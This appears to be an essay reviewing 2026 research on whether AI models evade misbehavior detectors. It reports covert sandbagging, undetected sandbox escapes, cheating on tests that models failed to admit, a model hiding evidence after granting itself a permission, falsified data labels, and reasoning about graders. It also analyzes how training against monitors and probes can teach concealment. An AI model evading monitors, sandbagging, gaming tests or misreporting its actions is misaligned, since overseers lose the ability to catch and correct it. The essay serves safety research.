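For Astra, OpenAI tested evasion more directly by instructing the model to misbehave and hide it. The largest difference between Astra and Sol was in sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. OpenAI told both models to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor that read the chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate wrong answers, compared with nearly 100% of Sol's. On a set of software tasks, the monitor caught none of Astra's sandbagging, but the models can't be compared there because Sol didn't sandbag even when told to. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't catch Astra reliably if the model tried to underperform covertly.

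Part of this failure has a cause other than Astra's capability. OpenAI also tested the first layer of the monitoring system it uses in practice. On the knowledge questions, that layer caught almost no sandbagging by either model, whether or not the instructions mentioned a monitor. A deliberate wrong answer looks much the same as an honest mistake, so this weakness predates Astra.

Other tests suggest a limit. OpenAI gave Astra hidden math problems that it could solve only with written reasoning, and a monitor with full access detected the work every time. In a test of sabotage in OpenAI's own codebase, a sensitive monitor that saw the whole record caught almost all of it. OpenAI infers that the risk may be largely confined to misbehavior that doesn't need written reasoning. That category grows, however, as models learn to do more without writing out their reasoning.

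In the most informative experiment, OpenAI changed only what it told Astra about monitoring, which is the test suggested earlier for telling deliberate evasion from drift. Astra rarely attacked the planted target on its own, so OpenAI instructed it to, then counted how many successful attacks a chain-of-thought monitor caught. The monitor caught all of them when the prompt didn't mention monitoring, substantially fewer when Astra was told only that a monitor was reading its reasoning, and fewer still when Astra was told to evade the monitor. A monitor with access to Astra's actions as well as its reasoning caught every attack.

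This is good evidence that Astra can take a monitor into account without being told to, and neither noise nor unfamiliar data explains that behavior. It is weaker evidence that Astra would hide its own misbehavior, because it was following an order to attack and might have read the message about the monitor as a hint that the user wanted secrecy. The effect also did not appear in the sandbagging test, where mentioning the monitor barely changed its detection rate.

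### The trends of December 2026

AISI has tracked several of these abilities across developers. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. In an informal note on an AISI report from May 2026, Taylor had written that when AIs deliberately do bad things, "they can usually be caught", but he already considered growing capability the main threat to that.

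The most widely noticed December figure came from simulated sandboxes, which restrict what a model can reach and do. AISI told models to escape while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without an alert in 45% of the attempts it actually made. An unidentified model that AISI calls DERWENT did so in 32%, and earlier models in less than 15%.

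Two details make the 45% less alarming. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off, and even so it refused in 64% of the runs, which the statistic leaves out. Over all runs, the share of undetected escapes was therefore about 16%. The figure also combines two abilities:

share of undetected escapes = share of attempts that escape × share of escapes that the monitor misses

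Suppose the monitor always misses 70% of escapes. A model that escapes in 20% of its attempts then does so undetected in 14% of them, and one that escapes in 65% does so undetected in about 45%, even though it is no better at hiding and the monitor is no worse. Without separate figures for the escape rate and the miss rate, the increase shows that more capable models escape undetected more often, but not that they have learned to look innocent. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

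AISI also found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. This result applies only to models that were explicitly told to leave the content out. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes all of these trends as weakening the properties that oversight depends on. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehavior that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trends will reverse on their own.

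### What models do without being told

A model that evades a monitor when asked may never do so unprompted. In July 2026 AISI reported how often five leading models cheated in cybersecurity tests when nobody asked them to, across 475 runs of each. All five cheated, but the more capable ones did not cheat more often, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). AISI thought the rate depended more on how developers had trained and aligned a model than on its capability.

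The cheating was still often hard to detect. Models frequently didn't mention it in their reasoning, and when asked afterward, they admitted it and called it wrong less than half the time. AISI doesn't think they were trying to deceive anyone. If that is right, much of this cheating escaped a chain-of-thought monitor without deliberate evasion, because the models wrote little about the step where they cheated. But AISI expects that more capable models could put more effort into concealment.

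When OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with Astra and with Sol, its monitor flagged serious unprompted misbehavior 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. But these counts depend on how much of each model's misbehavior the monitor catches. If it caught 80% of Sol's serious misbehavior but only 37% of Astra's, the two models would have misbehaved about equally often. The true difference in detection may well be much smaller, but some of the apparent improvement could come from Astra being harder to monitor.

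Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, ran a simulated research task in which Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs and Sol in 36 of 100. This test relies less on a monitor because false labels are visible in the output. However, Astra said in 41% of samples at one setting that it might be in a test, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5. Apollo therefore thought the low rates of misbehavior were weak evidence about the model's alignment.

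Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes the most direct evidence of deliberate evasion, which comes from early versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In one incident, the model gave itself a permission it shouldn't have had, then cleaned up the evidence and described the cleanup as innocent. Anthropic's researchers found that internal features associated with concealment and strategic manipulation were active at the time. A tool that translates the model's internal activity into words described the action as a cleanup to avoid detection.

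Such a tool is itself an imperfect detector, but here two methods of reading the model's activity agreed with its behavior. Nobody had told the model to hide anything. Anthropic said this behavior was extremely rare, and the final version seemed to behave better. Anthropic was also fairly confident that the model was trying to finish the user's task by unwanted means and had no hidden goal of its own. These cases show that deliberate evasion can happen, but not that it becomes more common as models become more capable.

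### Reasoning about graders and oversight

Before a model can deliberately evade a detector, it has to consider that one might exist. OpenAI calls this kind of reasoning metagaming, which covers thinking about a task's grading, rewards or monitoring rather than the task itself. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) traces it through a stage of the reasoning model o3's reinforcement learning that was meant only to improve capabilities.

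Over that stage, the share of alignment tests in which the model said it was in one rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tasks. Metagaming in the broader sense also increased on capability tests. Longer reasoning didn't explain the increase, since the rate also rose in a setting where reasoning length stayed about the same. In another setting, reasoning about the evaluation increased significantly when the model learned that a high score would block its deployment, but not when a low score would, so the model seemed to respond to the incentive.

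Later alignment training had uneven effects. The figures compare o3 late in the capabilities stage with the version that OpenAI released:

| Test | Metagaming before | Metagaming after | Misaligned actions before | Misaligned actions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Sandbagging on questions | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out two possible explanations for the improvement in the first row. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. They were still working on a way to tell the two apart.

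Schoen and Nitishinskaya stress that metagaming is not harmful by itself. In one test it became more common while the rate of misaligned actions stayed about level. It was also rare in actual use, appearing in about 0.01% of a sample of internal coding conversations. But they suspect that intensive reinforcement learning on capable models may generally favor metagaming, because knowing what a grader rewards helps a model score well on many tasks. If so, training would select for a prerequisite for deliberate evasion even if the reward included no detector.

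It is harder to establish whether this awareness changes behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the model's audit transcripts, readings of its internal activity connected a belief that it was in a test to a concrete choice, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size or even the direction of the effect on behavior.

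### Three levels of concealment

Holden Karnofsky's forum post *3 levels of threat obfuscation* separates three ways in which a model's misalignment could become hard to notice. Each demands more of the model than the one before:

- In the *training game*, the model aims for a good score on the current task and behaves well because it predicts that bad behavior would cost it reward. It would misbehave if it expected to score well and avoid detection.
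- In *deceptive alignment*, the model has some other aim and scores well for now because that serves its longer-term plan.
- In *gradient hacking*, the model also interferes with its own training, for example by performing worse whenever training starts to change its goals.

Karnofsky considers the training game very likely, because ordinary training may reward it directly. When human labelers make an error, a model that predicts their labels scores better than one that does what they intended. Deceptive alignment seems less likely to him, partly because it requires extra reasoning at every step, which training might eliminate as wasteful. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose conversation with Karnofsky prompted the post, estimated a 25% chance that it would become a major problem early enough to need attention now.

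The evidence from 2026 shows at most that models play the training game, not that they are deceptively aligned. Models reason about what graders reward, and Mythos Preview seems to have hidden a shortcut it took to finish a task. The distinction matters for testing, because developers can still expose a model that plays the training game by giving it a chance to misbehave where success earns a high score and no penalty. A deceptively aligned model might behave well even then.

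Karnofsky warns that developers could lose this advantage by correcting misbehavior. If they discover it in an audit months later and train against it, they may teach models to anticipate audits, and the result could look much like deceptive alignment. More capable models should learn this more easily. One commenter doubted that the boundary was ever sharp, since "performing well" could mean a high number now or one that nobody later revises, and training would usually reward both interpretations equally.

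Another commenter pointed out that misalignment can go unnoticed even when the model has no hidden plan for a detector to find. If a game always puts the coin at the right end of the level, a model may learn to go right instead of learning to get the coin, and it will score perfectly until someone moves the coin.

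## What each explanation implies for the use of detectors

When a detector starts to miss more misbehavior, a developer can refit it, change what training rewards, or look for evidence elsewhere. Which of these helps depends on why the detector is failing, and a remedy for one cause can make another worse.

### Remedies for each cause

Under ordinary drift, the model's behavior no longer matches the data the detector was trained on, so retraining on new labeled data should restore the detector's accuracy, as happened with Google DeepMind's probe on long prompts. New data also helped in the coding experiment by Wong and colleagues. Their first probe, built from general examples of deception, had an AUROC of 0.84 on the cheating that training produced. A new probe, fitted on outputs from three unmonitored runs that had ended in cheating, reached 0.983.

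They then used the new probe's flags as a penalty. When they repeated the same three runs with the training data in the same order, none ended in cheating, and the model's internal activity didn't shift away from the probe. In seven runs with the data in a different order, the probe still suppressed cheating, but its score for the same text fell by an average of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.24 for the first probe. Refitting had made the probe far more accurate, but training against it still pushed its scores down.

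Under adversarial selection, refitting the detector inside the training loop therefore continues the contest, because each new version has its own blind spots for training to find. Removing the reward for misbehavior matters more. The most direct way is to repair the flaw that makes cheating pay, but a developer can do that only after discovering the flaw. Another is to give the model tasks that it can do honestly. Wong and colleagues tried this by mixing easier problems into the training data and leaving the flaw in place:

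| Training problems | Share solved honestly at the start | Share of unmonitored runs that ended in cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 20% | 100% |
| Easy | 49% | 60% |

Cheating also started about 70 steps later on the easy problems, and doubling the length of those runs changed little. No detector was involved, so the improvement must have come from the rewards. This result agrees with the earlier arithmetic, in which hidden cheating spreads only where it earns more reward than honest work.

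How a developer responds to a flag also matters. Wong and colleagues compared penalizing flagged answers with discarding them so that they did not influence what the model learned to prefer. With probes, discarding completely prevented the shift in internal activity, but the model still learned to cheat in ways that the probe had missed from the start. With language-model judges, discarding did not help. Selection predicts these results, because cheating answers that go unflagged keep their full reward either way. Stronger penalties suppressed more cheating but also shifted the model's activity further, and with the heaviest graded penalty, 40% of runs collapsed into giving wrong answers.

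Combining these measures worked in a second setting, where a model answered medical questions and earned half the full reward for agreeing with a patient's wrong guess. The combination was easier questions, a lower threshold for flagging, and either discarding flagged answers (when the detector was a probe) or using a more capable judge. It cut agreement with wrong guesses by 22 to 23 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the faulty reward.

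*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* suggests a more indirect response. A judge that detects misbehavior would describe the problem in general terms, and developers would turn that description into principles for further training. Ideally, the model would learn to avoid the whole class of misbehavior, including versions the judge would miss. This seems plausible, but the post offers no experiment comparing it with a simple penalty. It also cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues as a warning about relying on filters. They trained a new model on another model's outputs after removing the reward hacks, and the new model still learned to cheat.

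Deliberate evasion is harder to fix, because a model may evade a detector that has never influenced its training. Haskins, Chughtai and Engels, in *Training on Documents About Monitoring Leads To CoT Obfuscation*, tested whether a model would hide its reasoning after learning from documents that the reasoning is monitored. They fine-tuned a model on two sets of invented documents. The first taught it to conceal product defects from customers. The second described a chain-of-thought monitor and said that the model would be shut down if its reasoning revealed the concealment. None of the documents contained an example of hidden reasoning, and no reward depended on the reasoning. The model kept denying defects but was less open about it in its reasoning. When *Monitorability Is Trainable* repeated the procedure, the monitor missed about 60% of the denials.

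The model would still expect someone to be watching if a developer refitted this monitor or kept it out of the reward. A developer could instead keep descriptions of its detectors out of the training data, or limit what the model can do if a detector fails. The experiment is artificial, since the documents that taught concealment also contained threats to punish it. But real training data contain a lot of public writing about monitoring, including papers about specific detectors.

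### Validating a model and training it

Even a detector that would be dangerous as a reward can be useful as a final check. The alignment researcher Matt MacDermott argues for this in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, which *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarizes. Suppose that a developer has many ideas for training a model, and 10% of them produce aligned models. A test passes 90% of the aligned models and fails 90% of the misaligned ones. If the developer discards every model that fails,

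aligned and passing = 0.10 × 0.90 = 9% of candidates

misaligned and passing = 0.90 × 0.10 = 9% of candidates

so half of the models that remain are aligned.

Now suppose the developer penalizes models for failing the test, and a small change to a model's weights lets it pass without becoming aligned. Every model learns to pass, so passing is no longer evidence of alignment, and the aligned share stays at about 10%.

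The second result assumes that the test is easy to circumvent. Suppose instead that the penalty makes a fraction h of the misaligned models aligned and teaches the rest to pass the test while still misaligned. The final aligned share is then 0.10 + 0.90 × h, which exceeds the one half achieved by discarding when h is above 44%. Both outcomes are possible, as the lie-detector experiment showed with its good and poor probes.

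Discarding models that fail is also expensive, because only 18% of candidates pass and a developer would need to train five or six models for each one it keeps. Testing several checkpoints of one model would cost less, but they share most of their training, so the test would probably miss many of the same problems in each.

Such shared misses weaken MacDermott's argument when selection is repeated. Suppose a developer trains several models with each recipe and accepts the recipe only if all of them pass. If every misaligned model has its own 10% chance of passing, this rule works extremely well. But suppose the misses depend on the recipe, so that 90% of misaligned recipes always produce models that fail and the other 10% always produce models that pass. The test still misses 10% of misaligned models on average. Aligned models pass 90% of the time in both cases.

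| Models tested per recipe | Aligned share of accepted recipes, independent misses | Aligned share, shared misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 90% | 47% |
| 5 | Over 99.9% | 40% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 28% |
| 20 | Over 99.9% | 12% |

If the test misses the same misaligned recipes every time, more testing lowers the aligned share, because aligned recipes occasionally trigger a false alarm and get rejected. After 20 tests the aligned share is close to the 10% that MacDermott expects from training against the test. Tolerating a few failures would avoid this decline, but only a test with different blind spots could raise the aligned share much above one half.

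Repeated selection can also turn into training. The developer MacDermott describes starts over after each failure, but a real one usually studies what went wrong and revises the recipe. Leaving false alarms aside, suppose each revision has a 1% chance of fixing the misalignment and a 9% chance of only removing the signs that the test detects. If the developer keeps revising until a model passes, only 10% of the models that pass will be aligned. That share depends only on how often a revision fixes the problem compared with how often it hides it, so the test's measured accuracy no longer matters. A developer should therefore count how many times a check's results have influenced the recipe, even if the check was never used to reward a model.

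Deliberate evasion undermines validation more directly. If misaligned models recognize the test and always pass it, 99% of the candidates pass: 90% that are misaligned and 9% that are aligned. About 9% of the models that pass are aligned, slightly less than the 10% without a test, because the test now discards only aligned models.

### Training on a model's internal activity

The argument for keeping some detectors out of training is strongest for probes, since many researchers hope to use a model's internal activity as the last check on its honesty. Others see the same activity as a way to train better models. *Intentional Design*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that developers now train a model, evaluate it and adjust their methods largely by guesswork, and proposes steering the model during training instead. Safety researchers criticized Goodfire's plans. Nanda responded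 with *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, the post quoted earlier for its argument that all training relies on proxies.

Nanda distinguishes a frozen probe from one that developers refit during training, perhaps every 100 steps. He thinks a developer who trains against a frozen probe can probably fit a new one afterward and use it as a check. Repeated refitting worries him more, because it could produce a model whose activity no such probe can read. He acknowledges that refitting would probably make the training more effective, so developers would have a reason to prefer the riskier method.

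One commenter objected that if a model has shifted its activity once and a new probe can still read it, that is no reason to expect the next shift to be unreadable. The second round should therefore be about as good a gamble as the first. Nanda replied that repeated refitting puts pressure on "the property of being probeable" itself. His conclusion holds even if the commenter is right about each round. If every round carried the same 5% risk of making the activity permanently unreadable, the total risk after 20 rounds would be 64%.

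Experiments can partly show how well a new probe works after a model has been trained against a frozen one. In *RL-Obfuscation*, Gupta and Jenner (2025) deliberately trained models to evade certain probes. They found that new probes missed much of the same behavior when the data used to fit them contained no examples of it. Nanda's plan therefore seems to require examples of the concealed behavior, which a developer may not have.

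Nanda also said he didn't know how much harder it is for a model to evade a probe when the probe affects only the reward than when gradient descent works through the probe itself. In the second case, training uses exact information about how each change in activity would alter the score. Wong and colleagues partly answered this by finding that an ordinary penalty in the reward was enough to shift the model's activity.

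Bronson Schoen, the critic mentioned earlier, co-wrote the OpenAI metagaming study. He warned that training on internal activity might leave no held-out detector to check the result. His objection assumes that a developer who trains only on outputs can still rely on the chain of thought and internal activity behind those outputs.

Nanda replied that different techniques need not all fail together. For example, if training breaks simple linear probes, more complex ones may survive. If it breaks all probes, developers might still use activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activity. A probe for one concept may also keep working after a probe for another has failed. He added that an outside researcher could easily test whether a company's method leads to concealment, but that the test should also show either that the method has failed at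 its purpose or that the damaged tool was useful. He thought that so far only probes for misuse had proved useful.

The evidence gives some support to both Schoen and Nanda. In the coding experiment, judges that weren't used in training also became less accurate, so keeping a detector out of the reward doesn't guarantee that it still works. The chain of thought can also become harder to monitor when developers train only on outputs. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two countermeasures that improved both monitorability and task performance compared with ordinary training. Both problems weaken Schoen's assumption, but they support his demand that developers show a held-out detector still works. Nanda's list of alternatives is useful only if someone checks that they fail independently.

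Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, takes a position between them. In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, he agrees that using interpretability tools to train language models in the straightforward way is almost certainly a very bad idea. But he thinks the human brain does something similar without the same problem. People feel distress when they believe a distant friend is suffering, so something in the brain must detect that belief and turn it into a reward signal. In his simplified account, that signal changes what people want, while their beliefs still change according to how well they predict events. The reward therefore puts no direct pressure on beliefs to become harder to detect.

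In February 2026, Byrnes added a footnote conceding that this was too simple. If a system already has two deceptive plans and only one sets off the detector, the reward will make the other more common. The system might also reach such a plan through a series of partly rewarded steps. This is adversarial selection as defined earlier. Byrnes's design would remove the direct pressure to create new ways of hiding, but the model could still make more use of the ones it had. This remaining weakness is serious, because in the runs that Wong and colleagues penalized with a probe, the model used existing mistakes first.

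One commenter suggested that the brain's method works because understanding other people is useful for many other things. Byrnes disagreed, because beliefs about other people can stay accurate but stop triggering the reaction. He noted that people often learn to avoid situations that set off unpleasant feelings while still understanding those situations. Another commenter proposed gradient routing, a technique that restricts which of a network's weights a training signal can change. Developers could use it to apply the detector's reward only to the weights responsible for desires. But it isn't clear that language models have such weights, or that developers could create them without making the models less capable.

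Byrnes also sees a dilemma in using a fixed AI judge to keep a model well behaved over a long period of learning. Strong training against the judge will teach the model to fool it, while weak training won't stop the model from gradually drifting from good conduct. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* offers more hope that regular correction, using several different judges, could keep the drift small. That seems most plausible if the rest of training causes only ordinary drift. If its rewards favor hidden misbehavior, every correction also selects for whatever the judges miss.

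### Restoring monitorability

A developer may also be able to repair the model instead of the detector. *Monitorability Is Trainable*, the Qualcomm study by Usman Anwar and others, tested this on three models that had lost monitorability for different reasons. Two were described earlier, one trained for shorter reasoning and the other on coding tests under pressure from a monitor. The third was trained on the documents that Haskins and colleagues designed, and had learned from them to deny product defects.

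The repair makes a model's reasoning more informative about what it does next. For each prompt, the model writes several chains of thought, each followed by an output. The reward for each pair is

[ln(probability of the output after its own reasoning) − ln(average probability of that output after each chain of thought in the group)] / length of the output

With eight samples, the part in brackets can reach ln 8, about 2.1, if the output is likely only after its own reasoning. It is zero if the output is equally likely after all eight pieces of reasoning, so a model that writes the same innocent paragraph before honest code and before a cheat gets no reward. Since the reward involves no monitor, training gives the model no particular detector to evade.

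However, a chain of thought can be informative without being readable. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) showed that a chain of thought must carry some information about the output for monitoring to work, but that this is not enough. A private code would carry plenty of information that no monitor could use. The later study therefore penalizes the model for changing which outputs follow a given chain of thought, to discourage it from giving old words new meanings.

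On the coding and customer-support models, the method had these results, with the same monitor before and after:

| | Coding model, before | Coding model, after | Support model, before | Support model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehavior | 86% | 27% | 56% | 25% |
| Share of it that the monitor flagged | 1.4% | 37% | 40% | 93% |
| Undetected misbehavior, as a share of all outputs | 85% | 17% | 34% | 2% |

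The figures for the support model cover only conversations about defective products. For the model with shortened reasoning, the researchers report that the method recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on science questions and kept 80% of the reduction in length. An appendix gives lower ratings for the repaired models, perhaps from a separate round of scoring, so the 56% may not be exact.

Without the penalty on changed meanings, cheating in the coding experiment fell further, to 11%, and the monitor flagged more of the remaining cheating. But the monitor also flagged 20% of the other solutions, up from 4% with the penalty, and the model solved only 21% of problems correctly instead of 49%.

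In a further test of what had changed in the coding model, the researchers gave one version's reasoning to the other version and let it write the code. The evasive model solved 12% of the problems when it followed its own reasoning and 48% when it followed the repaired model's, about as many as the repaired model itself. The evasive model could already write correct code when given suitable reasoning, but it rarely produced that reasoning itself. Much of the recovery therefore came from the model replacing cheating with honest work, and only part came from it being more open about its remaining cheats.

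This is some evidence that developers can reverse the damage, but little evidence of what caused it. The same treatment helped a model that had lost monitorability without any monitor, a model under selection from a monitor, and a model that had only read about one. If it also helped a fourth model, developers couldn't tell from that which of these had happened to that model. The treatment's success also doesn't show that the coding model concealed its cheating on purpose, because the reward could make informative reasoning more common either way.

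The repair phase also left out the task reward and the monitor's penalty, which together had rewarded hidden cheating. If selection caused the evasion, bringing both back could cause it again, whereas damage from ordinary drift should return only if the model's behavior changes again. The study does not show how well its repairs would hold up under further training or new pressure from a monitor. The earlier paper by Anwar, Bakker and colleagues used a similar reward during training against a monitor to prevent the loss instead of repairing it, which may be safer if selection is the cause.

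Including a monitor in the reward doesn't always encourage concealment. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) tested three methods for training models to say how a change to the prompt had influenced them, one of which based rewards on judges' assessments of the reasoning and the answer. All three generally improved monitorability, by amounts that depended on the model and the monitor. The reward-based method rewarded the model for disclosing an influence on its answer, so the model had less incentive to hide anything than when a monitor penalizes it for revealing a cheat that earns reward. *Monitorability Is Trainable* cites an earlier attempt to reward monitor accuracy directly, which brought only limited and inconsistent gains.
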